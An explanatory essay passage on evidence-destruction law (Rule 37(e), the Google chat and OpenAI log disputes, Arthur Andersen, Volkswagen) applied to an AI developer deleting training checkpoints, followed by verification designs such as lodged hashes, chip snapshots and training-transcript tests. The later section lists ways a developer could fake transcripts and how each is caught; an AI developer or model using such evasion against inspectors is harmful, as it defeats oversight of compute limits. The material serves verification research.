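Developers overwrite most of their checkpoints for ordinary reasons, so a tribunal needs a way to identify the few deliberate deletions. In civil lawsuits, US federal courts assess the loss of electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Judges have applied the rule to office chats, and publishers suing OpenAI have asked a New York court to apply it to an AI system's logs. No known ruling addresses a lost checkpoint.

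### What Rule 37(e) requires

A party has to preserve information once it knows, or should know, that the information may matter in a lawsuit, even one not yet filed. It must then stop routine deletion of the relevant records, usually by sending its staff a preservation notice, which American lawyers call a litigation hold. Breaking another retention law doesn't automatically breach this duty. A developer that deleted safety documents earlier than California's AI law allows would face sanctions under Rule 37(e) only if it should also have foreseen a lawsuit in which they mattered.

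If the duty existed, the court considers whether the party took reasonable steps. The rule doesn't require perfection, so a company that loses a well-protected server in a flood has done nothing wrong. The court also checks whether anyone can restore the data or get it elsewhere, for example from a backup or the other person in an email exchange. If so, the data doesn't count as lost.

What the court may do next depends on harm and on state of mind. If the loss has hurt the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might make the careless party pay for reconstructing the data, or let the jury hear how the data disappeared. The severest measures require a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. The court may then presume that the lost data was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or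 must presume this, or decide the whole case against the party. (Destroying records to obstruct an investigation can also be a crime.)

In *Residential Funding* (2002), a dispute over emails on a lender's backup tapes, the federal appeals court in New York allowed an adverse inference for negligence. The drafters of the present rule, which took effect in December 2015, rejected that decision for electronic data, even where the negligence was gross. They reasoned that carelessly lost data might have helped either side, and that fear of sanctions was making companies keep too much data at great expense.

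Critics think the rule lets careless parties off too lightly. Shira Scheindlin, the New York judge whose *Zubulake* decisions shaped the modern duty to preserve, warned in 2013 that a draft with a similar requirement would create perverse incentives and encourage sloppiness. Intent is also hard to prove, because the party that deleted the data usually holds the best evidence of it. *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) makes this slightly easier, at least in New York's federal courts, where it is enough to show that intent was more likely than not. Scheindlin's concern applies especially to AI developers, who configure their own deletion software and could save money by doing it carelessly. Making them pay for the harm would address much of that concern, provided that a court can measure the harm in money.

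### Overwritten footage and recovered crash data

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. National Transportation Safety Board investigators asked for security footage of the work, but Boeing's system kept recordings for only 30 days. It had erased the footage about eleven weeks before the accident, when no one yet had a reason to save it. Because the system would have erased the footage whatever it showed, the loss was not evidence of its contents.

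Boeing also couldn't produce any record of the plug's removal, and that gap was much more informative. Company procedure required workers to document such a removal so that someone would inspect the refitted parts. In June 2025, the Board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its workers in following this procedure. As with the missing arrest record in the Diallo case, the missing paperwork suggested that someone had skipped a required step rather than destroyed a document. Investigators had better evidence about the bolts themselves, including a photograph Boeing employees had taken of the closed plug with bolts missing.

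The 2025 trial over a Tesla crash shows why a court should ask whether data is really gone. In 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the Tesla had sent crash data to the company's servers and deleted its own copy. For years, the company said it didn't have the data. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla found the copy on its servers too. Tesla admitted it had handled the matter clumsily but denied hiding anything. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it.

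Rule 37(e) allows an adverse presumption only about lost data, so it doesn't apply to data that an expert recovers. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the file is stored, and the contents remain until other data overwrites them. Inspectors should therefore try to recover deleted checkpoints, and look for copies in backups and cloud accounts, before anyone draws an inference from the deletion. Recovery would be less likely than in the Tesla case, though, because a busy training cluster soon reuses the space.

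### One practice at Google, three results

Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched "history" on. When lawsuits began, Google told several hundred employees to preserve relevant chats, but it kept the automatic deletion running and let each of them decide which chats to save. Google could have switched history on for all of them centrally but did not do so until February 2023.

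| Case | Who decided it | The judge's view of the chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Google (2023) | A jury | Google intended to deprive Epic of them | Jurors could infer that they were unfavourable, and Google had to pay legal fees |
| United States v. Google, on search (2024) | A judge | Google failed to keep them, but an inference wouldn't change the result | A warning |
| United States v. Google, on advertising technology (2025) | A judge | Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions | None at that stage |

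Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, had sued Google over its app store. Judge James Donato found that Google had acted with intent, largely because it could easily have stopped deleting chats and because surviving chats showed employees asking each other to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects. He told jurors that they could, but didn't have to, infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic.

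In the search case, the government wanted Judge Amit Mehta to infer from the missing chats that Google had meant to harm competition. He had already found Google liable for its conduct's effect on the market, which other evidence proved, so liability did not depend on intent. He declined to impose sanctions but warned that Google might not avoid them next time. Judge Leonie Brinkema took much the same approach in the advertising case.

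So the judges didn't disagree about the deletion. Mehta and Brinkema were deciding the facts themselves and knew they didn't need an inference, whereas Donato couldn't know how jurors would weigh the rest of Epic's evidence. The odds rule also shows that an inference adds little to an already strong case, since even a likelihood ratio of 15 raises a probability of 95% only to 99.7%.

This approach saves effort, but it does little to deter deletion when a company expects to lose. If the deletion works, a hopeless case becomes a close one, and if it doesn't, the company faces no extra penalty. A fine or an order to pay costs would correct this.

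### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and many book authors also sued, and most of the cases are now in one New York court. The dispute is partly about how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, so the logs of its answers are important evidence.

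In January 2025, the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted. The publishers raised the issue again in May, and on 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

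OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted conversations could add little to the tens of billions it still had, and that keeping them overrode users' privacy. Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused three days after the original order. She wasn't convinced by OpenAI's assumption that the deleted chats resembled the others. A user might, for example, have found a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the chats. Such deletions could distort the evidence and so harm the publishers, but they wouldn't reveal anything about OpenAI's state of mind, because OpenAI hadn't chosen what disappeared.

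In June, OpenAI (2025) objected to the order, telling the district judge, Sidney Stein, that it threatened the privacy rights of hundreds of millions of users. Stein left the order in force. Wang ended the general duty as of 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside and those of certain accounts the publishers had identified. For four and a half months, the order had covered chats that people outside the lawsuit had asked OpenAI to delete. Preserving checkpoints or chip readings would seldom raise this privacy problem.

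The parties also fought over a sample of the logs. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later refused to hand over the full sample. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) told Wang that it had offered to find relevant logs by n-gram matching, which searches for shared runs of words. In December, OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosing so much private information was out of proportion to the needs of the case. In January 2026, Stein upheld the order to produce the sample.

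By then, OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, which Wang called "unusable". The publishers received a more readable version only a week before the deadline for gathering facts (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

### The deleted book datasets

The authors complain that OpenAI deleted two datasets of books from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. OpenAI did so in 2022, about a year before the first authors sued. Whether it had a duty to keep the datasets depends on whether it should have foreseen such a lawsuit by then. A company might delete pirated books to hide infringement, or because it has learned that it shouldn't have them.

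OpenAI first said it deleted the data because it was no longer using it, then argued that its reasons were confidential between it and its lawyers. Wang ordered it to hand over the lawyers' messages. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026), Stein said at a hearing on 16 January 2026 that the messages might be protected after all, but that changing its position was "not a good look" for OpenAI. American courts generally don't hold a valid claim of lawyer-client confidentiality against a party, but OpenAI's shifting explanation can still cast doubt on its original reason, whatever the messages contain.

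In July 2026, the authors' lawyers were still planning a motion of their own about the destroyed book data.

### The sanctions motion of July 2026

The publishers had already asked for contempt and sanctions in a letter to Wang, as MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reported. In March 2026, she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older logs but postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July, the publishers filed a full motion. Its public version has many blacked-out passages, which cover some of the testimony that it relies on. The main allegations are these:

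- OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, including chats that users had erased themselves, and nearly all its logs of requests from outside software.
- It compressed tens of billions of other chats, on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them.
- It let more than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappear while the preservation order was in force, and replaced them with others. It replaced a further 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.
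- It told the court in May 2025 that it had no means of searching large sets of logs for particular content. Yet its internal Project Giraffe, which tested for copied text in ChatGPT's answers, had assembled 78 million searchable conversations by June 2023.

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want a jury instruction, payment of their costs, and a binding finding that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work.

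OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal answer in mid-August, OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the conduct at issue as routine in a heavily contested case. In earlier correspondence, OpenAI had maintained that Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers', and that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025.

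Each side has also accused the other of destroying evidence. The publishers say that OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search results from a computer in November 2024. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive and that no data was lost. It accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

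Under Rule 37(e), some of the publishers' allegations look stronger than others. Compressed logs aren't lost if OpenAI can decompress them, as it did for the sample, so that complaint is about cost and delay. The 88 million older logs may replace part of what OpenAI deleted, but the publishers say those logs contain no examples of ChatGPT fetching articles from the web to answer a question. An innocent company with a privacy policy would also delete chats when users ask, so those deletions are weak evidence of intent.

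The alleged loss of chats from the sample is more serious because it came after an explicit order, and it could also distort the result. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in 1,000 of the retained chats copies a news article, but one in 200 of the lost chats did. If OpenAI replaced two million lost chats in the 20 million sample with retained ones, the sample would contain about 20,000 copies instead of 28,000. But a distorted sample doesn't prove intent. An automatic process that nobody stopped would produce the same loss, although Donato was willing to find intent at Google partly because it had let such a process run.

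The publishers may not need to prove intent, because they also rely on Rule 37(b), which lets a court punish disobedience to a court order, including by treating disputed facts as established. OpenAI can answer that it tried to comply. In May 2025, it told Wang that it was taking the steps it could, and she acknowledged that it had begun. The publishers now cite testimony that they say shows it took no steps. In February 2026, Wang still regarded compliance as an open issue.

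No public report of a ruling on the motion had appeared by early December. As of 2 November, the court had also not decided whether training on the articles was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Signs of a suspicious loss, applied to the missing checkpoints

In version two of the example, suppose the undeclared run lasted from 1 March to 11 April and the inspecting body sent the developer a preservation notice on 20 April. When inspectors arrived in May, the checkpoints were gone.

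The date of the loss matters most. If the software overwrote the checkpoints during training, as it did with every other run, the developer is in Boeing's position with the security footage. A loss on 21 April, within two days of the notice, is stronger evidence of deliberate destruction. Suppose a compliant developer forgot to stop its routine deletions, which happen at a random time once every 60 days. The chance of one falling in those two days is 1 in 30. If half of violators would delete their checkpoints in the same two days, such a loss is 15 times as likely from a violator as from this compliant developer, a likelihood ratio of 15. But if the routine deletion always happens on the 21st of the month, the loss closely followed the notice only because of when the inspectors sent it, and the question becomes why nobody stopped the deletion.

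A selective loss also needs explaining. If an accident destroyed one continuous six-week stretch of a two-year archive, the stretch could start in any of 99 weeks, so it would match the suspected run exactly only about 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if inspectors chose those six weeks because they had noticed the gap, since the two would then match by construction.

Courts should then compare the loss with the developer's retention schedule and with what it did after other runs. If the developer normally kept one checkpoint a week for a year, and still has them for its declared runs, it should explain why the others are missing. The history of the software's settings may show the reason. A company-wide switch to keeping only ten checkpoints, made in January after warnings about full disks, looks routine, but the same switch made on 21 April for one project does not. Leaving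 a setting unchanged can also be a fault, as it was when Google did so after its duty to preserve records had begun.

Changing explanations are harder to judge. A developer might first deny that the checkpoints ever existed, then say that the software overwrote them, and finally refuse to discuss the reason. The developer may be lying, or the company may be so large that the first person to answer didn't know. Inspectors can reduce the doubt by asking someone with access to the deletion logs for one written explanation, then checking it against the logs.

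These signs often have one cause. If an engineer changes a setting on 21 April to delete one run's checkpoints, that single act produces the suspicious date, the selective loss and the departure from the schedule. A tribunal therefore shouldn't multiply three likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent.

If the engineer did this to defeat the inspection, a tribunal following Rule 37(e) could presume that the checkpoints were unfavorable to the developer. It would still need the power readings or other evidence to conclude that they would have shown a run above the limit. If repair records confirm that a storage failure destroyed the checkpoints on the same day, the timing was a coincidence.

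## Corporate document destruction and the crimes it led legislators to create

Civil sanctions for lost evidence fall mainly on the company, but destroying evidence can also be a crime, for which the employee who did it may go to prison. Much of this criminal law grew out of corporate scandals in which staff destroyed documents shortly before anyone formally told them to stop. None of the scandals involved AI, but an AI developer that expects an inspection could also destroy records before anyone formally tells it to keep them.

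### Arthur Andersen and the Enron papers

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The U.S. Supreme Court described the events in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). On 9 October 2001, one of Andersen's lawyers, Nancy Temple, noted that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, was "highly probable". The next day, a partner urged 89 employees at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy. He said that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and a lawsuit came the next day, "that's great". On 20 October, three days after the SEC had asked Enron for documents, Temple told Andersen's Enron crisis team to follow the policy.

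From 23 October, Andersen's Enron team destroyed large amounts of paper and electronic files. On 31 October, the lead partner, David Duncan, picked up a document marked "smoking gun" and began to destroy it in front of one of the firm's investigators. The SEC served Andersen with a demand for its records on 8 November, and Duncan's secretary told staff the next day to stop shredding. The firm's policy prohibited staff from destroying anything related to threatened litigation, so anyone who had followed all of it would have stopped weeks earlier.

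At the time, federal law made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" another person to withhold or destroy documents, but that provision didn't cover people who shredded documents themselves. Prosecutors therefore charged Andersen with persuading its own employees. The jury deadlocked after seven days and convicted the firm after three more. Jurors said afterwards that they based their decision on an email in which Temple suggested deleting some words from a memo, not on the shredding.

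In May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because of the judge's instructions to the jury. She had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. At the government's request, she had also dropped "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and added "impede", so jurors only had to find that Andersen meant to interfere with official fact-finding. A manager who enforces an ordinary retention policy may innocently intend the same thing, since companies adopt such policies partly to keep information from outsiders, including the government. The instructions also let jurors convict without finding that Andersen had any particular proceeding in mind.

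The Court didn't find the shredding innocent. The government chose not to retry Andersen, which by then had about 200 of its 28,000 employees left. A tribunal that had inferred from the shredding that Andersen's files were damaging would probably have been right, because the firm had let Enron use an accounting treatment that its own experts called a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules.

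### Tobacco documents in Australia

Rolah McCabe, an Australian woman with lung cancer, sued British American Tobacco's Australian company in 2001. The trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the company had used its document retention policy to destroy thousands of documents in 1998, at a time when no smoker was suing it. In March 2002, he struck out its defence because McCabe could no longer have a fair trial, and a jury awarded her A$700,000.

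The Victorian Court of Appeal reversed this in December 2002, after McCabe had died. It held that a judge could impose such a sanction for destroying documents before a lawsuit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. Companies that expected lawsuits but didn't yet face one therefore had considerable freedom to destroy harmful documents.

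The state of Victoria responded with the Crimes (Document Destruction) Act 2006. The Act makes it an offence to destroy or conceal a document knowing that it is reasonably likely to be required as evidence in a current or future legal proceeding, and intending to keep it out of that proceeding. Authorising or permitting another person to do this is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors can prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the destruction. A companion Act lets judges in civil cases draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof when documents are missing.

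### The American offences of 2002

The Senate Judiciary Committee complained in *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002) that prosecutors had to rely on a "legal fiction", charging Andersen for telling people to shred documents instead of for shredding them. In July 2002, while Andersen's case was still in the courts, Congress added two offences to the federal criminal code through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

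| | Section 1519 | Section 1512(c)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying | Altering, destroying or concealing, or trying to |
| Evidence covered | Any record, document or tangible object | A record, document or other object |
| State of mind | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence | Corruptly, with intent to make the evidence unavailable or unreliable |
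| What the law protects | Any matter within a US agency's jurisdiction, or a bankruptcy case | An official federal proceeding |
| Maximum sentence | 20 years | 20 years |

Sections 1519 and 1512(c) overlap, but each covers some cases that the other doesn't. Justice Kagan (2015) gives an example of each in *Yates v. United States*. An FBI investigation is a matter within a US agency's jurisdiction, but courts don't treat it as an official proceeding, so only section 1519 applies. A federal lawsuit between two companies is an official proceeding but ordinarily not an agency matter, so only section 1512(c) applies.

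Both can apply before an investigation opens. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an official proceeding "need not be pending or about to be instituted" when the destruction happens. In cases under section 1512(c)(2), the catch-all clause, appeals courts still require prosecutors to show that the accused had a particular proceeding in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024). *Arthur Andersen* suggests the same requirement for section 1512(c)(1).

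Section 1519 goes further, because it covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. The Senate committee did not want a technical requirement that the destruction be linked to a pending or imminent matter. DeVries (2017) argues in *20 Years for Clearing Your Browser History?* that the wording is too vague. Read literally, it might cover a journalist who routinely deletes source material to avoid some hypothetical investigation, even without intent to obstruct one.

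Courts have avoided the most extreme reading of section 1519's "contemplation" clause. David Kernell, a student who broke into the politician Sarah Palin's email account in 2008, deleted the evidence from his computer and wrote online that he feared the FBI. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2012 but held that the clause requires an intent to obstruct. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the accused must also have had a specific investigation in mind. The federal appeals court in New York held that section 1519 doesn't require this, and another appeals court overruled a Pennsylvania decision that had required it. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

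Volkswagen's case shows how section 1512(c) applies to deletion just before a preservation notice. The company had programmed its diesel cars to cheat on US emissions tests. In August 2015, as it prepared to admit this to regulators, employees in Germany learned that a preservation notice was coming. About 40 people at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the companies later recovered. In March 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction under section 1512(c), and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty for all three.

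### A fisherman and a riot

John Yates, a commercial fisherman, had his crew throw undersized red grouper overboard after an official told him to bring the fish back to port. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519 with destroying a "tangible object". In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for Yates by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority concluded that the term covers only objects used "to record or preserve information", because Congress was concerned with corporate fraud. The fifth ruled for Yates on narrower grounds. Justice Kagan dissented, writing that throwing a fish overboard obstructs an investigation just as much as throwing away the ship's catch log.

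*Fischer v. United States* (2024) arose from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Prosecutors had charged Joseph Fischer under section 1512(c)(2), which punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this clause covers only conduct that impairs, or attempts to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding. The clause is still broader than a ban on shredding because, as the Court explained, it also covers creating false evidence and interfering with witness testimony or "intangible information".

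### What the offences would cover in an AI case

These laws may not protect an AI inspection. Section 1519 requires a matter within the jurisdiction of a US agency, and section 1512(c) requires an official federal proceeding. If a developer destroyed checkpoints to defeat an inquiry under California's frontier AI law, the inquiry alone wouldn't meet either requirement, though state offences might apply. An international inspection body is in a similar position unless a US agency enforces the treaty domestically. But if the SEC were investigating whether the developer had lied to investors about the same training run, the logs and checkpoints could both matter to that federal investigation.

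Logs and checkpoints would almost certainly count as records. Prosecutors have applied section 1519 to deleted computer files and browser history, and a storage drive fits even the narrow definition in *Yates*, but no known ruling applies either offence to a checkpoint. Destroying AI chips is a harder case under section 1519, because a chip performs calculations but preserves little information once it loses power. In a dispute about a compute limit, a court might treat a destroyed chip like the grouper in *Yates*, which was physical evidence but not an object used to record information. If there were an official proceeding, section 1512(c)(1) would be the safer charge, because the justices who narrowed "tangible object" accepted that "other object" there has its ordinary, wider meaning.

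Suppose the developer's software automatically deletes all but the latest ten checkpoints, and the managers do nothing after they learn of an investigation. If they forgot about the setting, they lack the intent that both offences require. If they deliberately left it on to erase the evidence, prosecutors could argue that they destroyed it knowingly. The defence could answer that the managers took no action, and that an ordinary retention policy is lawful under *Arthur Andersen*. No known decision settles this for automated deletion of AI records. A manager who shortens the retention period because an investigation is likely is easier to prosecute, because prosecutors can point to a deliberate act and its date.

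An employee who corruptly persuades a colleague to destroy records to keep them from being used in an official proceeding can face up to 20 years in prison under section 1512(b). Anyone who conspires to do this faces the same maximum. The company can be liable too, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

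An engineer who tells an AI agent to erase the checkpoints doesn't persuade another person, so section 1512(b) fits badly. A court would probably treat the engineer as the one who destroyed the records, but this is untested. If an agent deletes records that nobody wanted to remove, no human has the intent the offences require.

Section 1512 expressly applies outside the United States, so a foreign developer could violate it by deleting files in its own country to frustrate an American proceeding. Volkswagen's plea supports this, but because the company admitted the charge, no court had to rule on a challenge to it. Section 1519 has no such clause, and American courts normally presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Even under section 1512, the United States might never gain custody of the employees responsible. Germany, for example, doesn't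 extradite its own citizens to the United States.

Openly refusing access is also different from hiding evidence. If a developer states which checkpoints it has and why it won't produce them, it may be fined for refusing access, but it probably hasn't "concealed" anything. Forging training logs to make a run look smaller is much more likely to be a crime under either section.

### Deterrence and the records that nobody creates

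The threat of prison can deter the employees whose help a company would need to destroy records. Deleting six weeks of checkpoints might save a developer a $100 million fine, but the engineer who runs the command gets little of that money and personally risks prison. Although the sentence would usually be well below the maximum, even the 15 to 21 months that DeVries estimates for a first offender under the federal sentencing guidelines would give a salaried engineer a strong reason to refuse.

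The threat of prosecution for destroying records may be weakest for people who already fear prison for what the records would prove. It may also fail to deter employees who panic and delete files before anyone has explained the law to them.

There is little evidence on whether the offences changed behaviour. Ten years after Congress passed them, Treasury & Risk's *The SOX Provision That Could Blindside Your Company* (2012) reported that corporate lawyers were increasingly concerned about section 1519. That suggests companies had noticed the law, but not that they destroyed fewer documents. Prosecution counts are a poor measure of behaviour, because widening an offence increases prosecutions even if people act as before, and successful destruction may never be discovered.

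The scandals provide weak evidence about deterrence. Andersen's staff stopped shredding once the SEC had served the firm, so a formal demand clearly affected them. But Volkswagen's employees deleted files 13 years after Congress had made it a crime to destroy evidence before a proceeding began. They may not have known the American law, or may have thought that only the preservation notice mattered. We can't tell from one failure how many other employees the law deterred.

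Companies may respond to these sections by creating fewer records. Neither section requires a company to write anything down, so a cautious lawyer can advise staff to discuss a dangerous test result by phone. Michael Oxley, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, warned the Supreme Court in *Honorable Michael Oxley Amicus Brief*, filed in Yates's case, that reading the Act too broadly would burden businesses and individuals. DeVries adds that broad enforcement could encourage people to encrypt their data. A company that fears prosecution may instead keep far more records than it needs.

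For AI developers, the loss would probably be greatest among messages, safety memos and optional tests, which show what people knew. They would still need to create checkpoints, but more developers might adopt very short retention schedules, which would make missing checkpoints harder to interpret.

This side effect seems a poor reason to leave deliberate destruction unpunished, because a developer could then create the same records and delete them as soon as they became dangerous. It better supports requiring certain records in addition to punishing their destruction. Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors to keep their audit papers for five years, and the SEC later extended the period to seven. The Senate committee thought that such a clear rule might have prevented the shredding of countless Andersen documents.

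## Designing records and access rules so that gaps can be interpreted

Once a rule requires a developer to keep certain records, the developer can't say that it had no reason to keep them. An AI agreement could also rule out in advance other innocent explanations for missing records or refused access. It could let inspectors determine when records were lost, recognise a substitute file, and examine a model without exposing its weights. Most of the tools for this exist only as designs or small experiments.

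### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a standard program called a hash function. The developer lodges it with the inspecting body when creating the file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about a file as large and unpredictable as a checkpoint.

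A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes. If the developer in the example saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes for six weeks, it would have 1,260 checkpoints, and their fingerprints would take up about 40 kilobytes in total. If it later produced a checkpoint for 15 March, inspectors could compute that file's fingerprint and compare it with the one the developer had lodged. A mismatch would mean that the developer had produced a different file.

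The agreement must also set deadlines for entries so that inspectors can tell when a gap occurred. Suppose every data centre must submit an entry each day, even when it trains nothing. Inspectors would notice a missing entry the next morning, while backups still exist and people remember what happened. If an entry lists a file that is missing, the developer can't claim that its software never saved it.

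Inspectors could also use the entries to measure how often developers lose files, which nobody knows yet. Each month they could request a few files at random, without suspecting anyone. If a developer has lost 10% of the files it should have, a request for 20 will reveal at least one loss 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Measured rates could replace some of the guesses in the odds rule. A duty to report losses within days would help honest developers, who could report an accident before anyone asked about that period.

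Lodging a log's fingerprint doesn't preserve the log, and a developer can lodge the fingerprint of a forged log as easily as that of a real one. A developer that hides a whole training run will lodge nothing about it, so inspectors need evidence from the chips to find the run.

### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to get it:

1. Software built into each chip interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a fingerprint of this snapshot where the developer can't alter it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
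2. For every training run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data in the order the model saw it, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. Governments keep a register of who owns which chips. Inspectors choose chips from it at random, look for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer supplies the matching transcript. Inspectors re-run parts of the training and check that they get nearly the same weights.

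If all 10,000 chips in the example spent the six weeks on one run, the run would pass the limit after about 29 days. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the rate in Shavit's calculations, each chip would have a 73% chance of recording the over-limit model in the remaining 13 days. An inspector who checked two chips would find such a snapshot 93% of the time.

A larger stock of chips makes the search harder. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations. Watching 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the nuclear agency had in 2021.

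A snapshot in this scheme contains only a fragment of a model, so without the transcript nobody can tell whether it came from a large run or a small one. Developers would therefore have to keep transcripts of small runs too. Shavit compares the checks to a financial audit and calls refusing them "an indication of guilt", but doesn't say how strong an indication or what to conclude when a developer loses a transcript by accident. An unexplained snapshot is better evidence than a missing file, because it shows that the chip held part of a model the developer can't account for.

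A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the limit. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short number the developer declares. An agreement would need an exception for developers that openly build on an older model, and would have to add the older model's compute to that of the new run.

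The scheme remains a design. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and some chips would need exemptions because they do other work, such as climate modelling. Snapshots can't rule out a forbidden run on exempt or unregistered chips.

### Checking that a transcript is genuine

Re-running the whole training would cost as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper tests. Their main test relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For any piece of training text,

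memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text

In an accurate transcript, this value usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text, then fades. Inspectors can check this with 1% of the data. The new tests add about 1.3% to the training compute, not counting any stretches that inspectors re-run. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one bit of the dataset then changes both, so it is very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same model.

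The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion. Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of cheating on GPT-2:

| Attempt | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining two runs to hide the training before the join | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier declared data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation peak |
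| Training on extra, undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by re-running that stretch |
| Declaring more data than the model saw | Too many declared texts without memorisation |

Undeclared data matters most for a compute limit. The tests can miss a modest amount added in a few places, but a run far over the limit needs much more than that. However, the largest model tested had 1 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the tests work on one with 200 billion. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The method doesn't cover this training because the developer can't commit in advance to data that doesn't exist yet.

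Choi and colleagues assume that the developer hands over a complete transcript, so they don't say what to conclude if part of it is missing. Their methods suggest how to repair a gap, though. Suppose a developer kept daily checkpoints for six weeks but lost one week of them. If the data and settings survive, inspectors can re-run that week using about a sixth of the original compute, and a match with the next surviving checkpoint would clear the developer. They could first use much less compute to test whether that checkpoint shows traces of the missing week's data. Inspectors can't use either method if the whole transcript is gone.

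Later work has made it easier to repeat training exactly. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh recorded rounding decisions during training, which let them reproduce small models exactly on different types of chip. Differences between machines are therefore becoming a weaker excuse for a failed check. But in July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem, so a transcript that passes the checks is good evidence but not proof.

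### Depositing copies with a third party

The developer could also deposit encrypted copies of its records with a neutral organisation, so that a fire or a careless engineer couldn't destroy the only copy. If decrypting the records requires the developer's part of the key, the developer can still refuse access, but everyone will know that the records exist.

Depositing checkpoints with an outside organisation creates a risk of theft. An organisation that held checkpoints from several developers would be a prime target for spies, and the government of the country where it kept them might seize them. A compliant developer would therefore have a good reason to refuse, so a rule requiring deposits could create the ambiguity it was supposed to remove.

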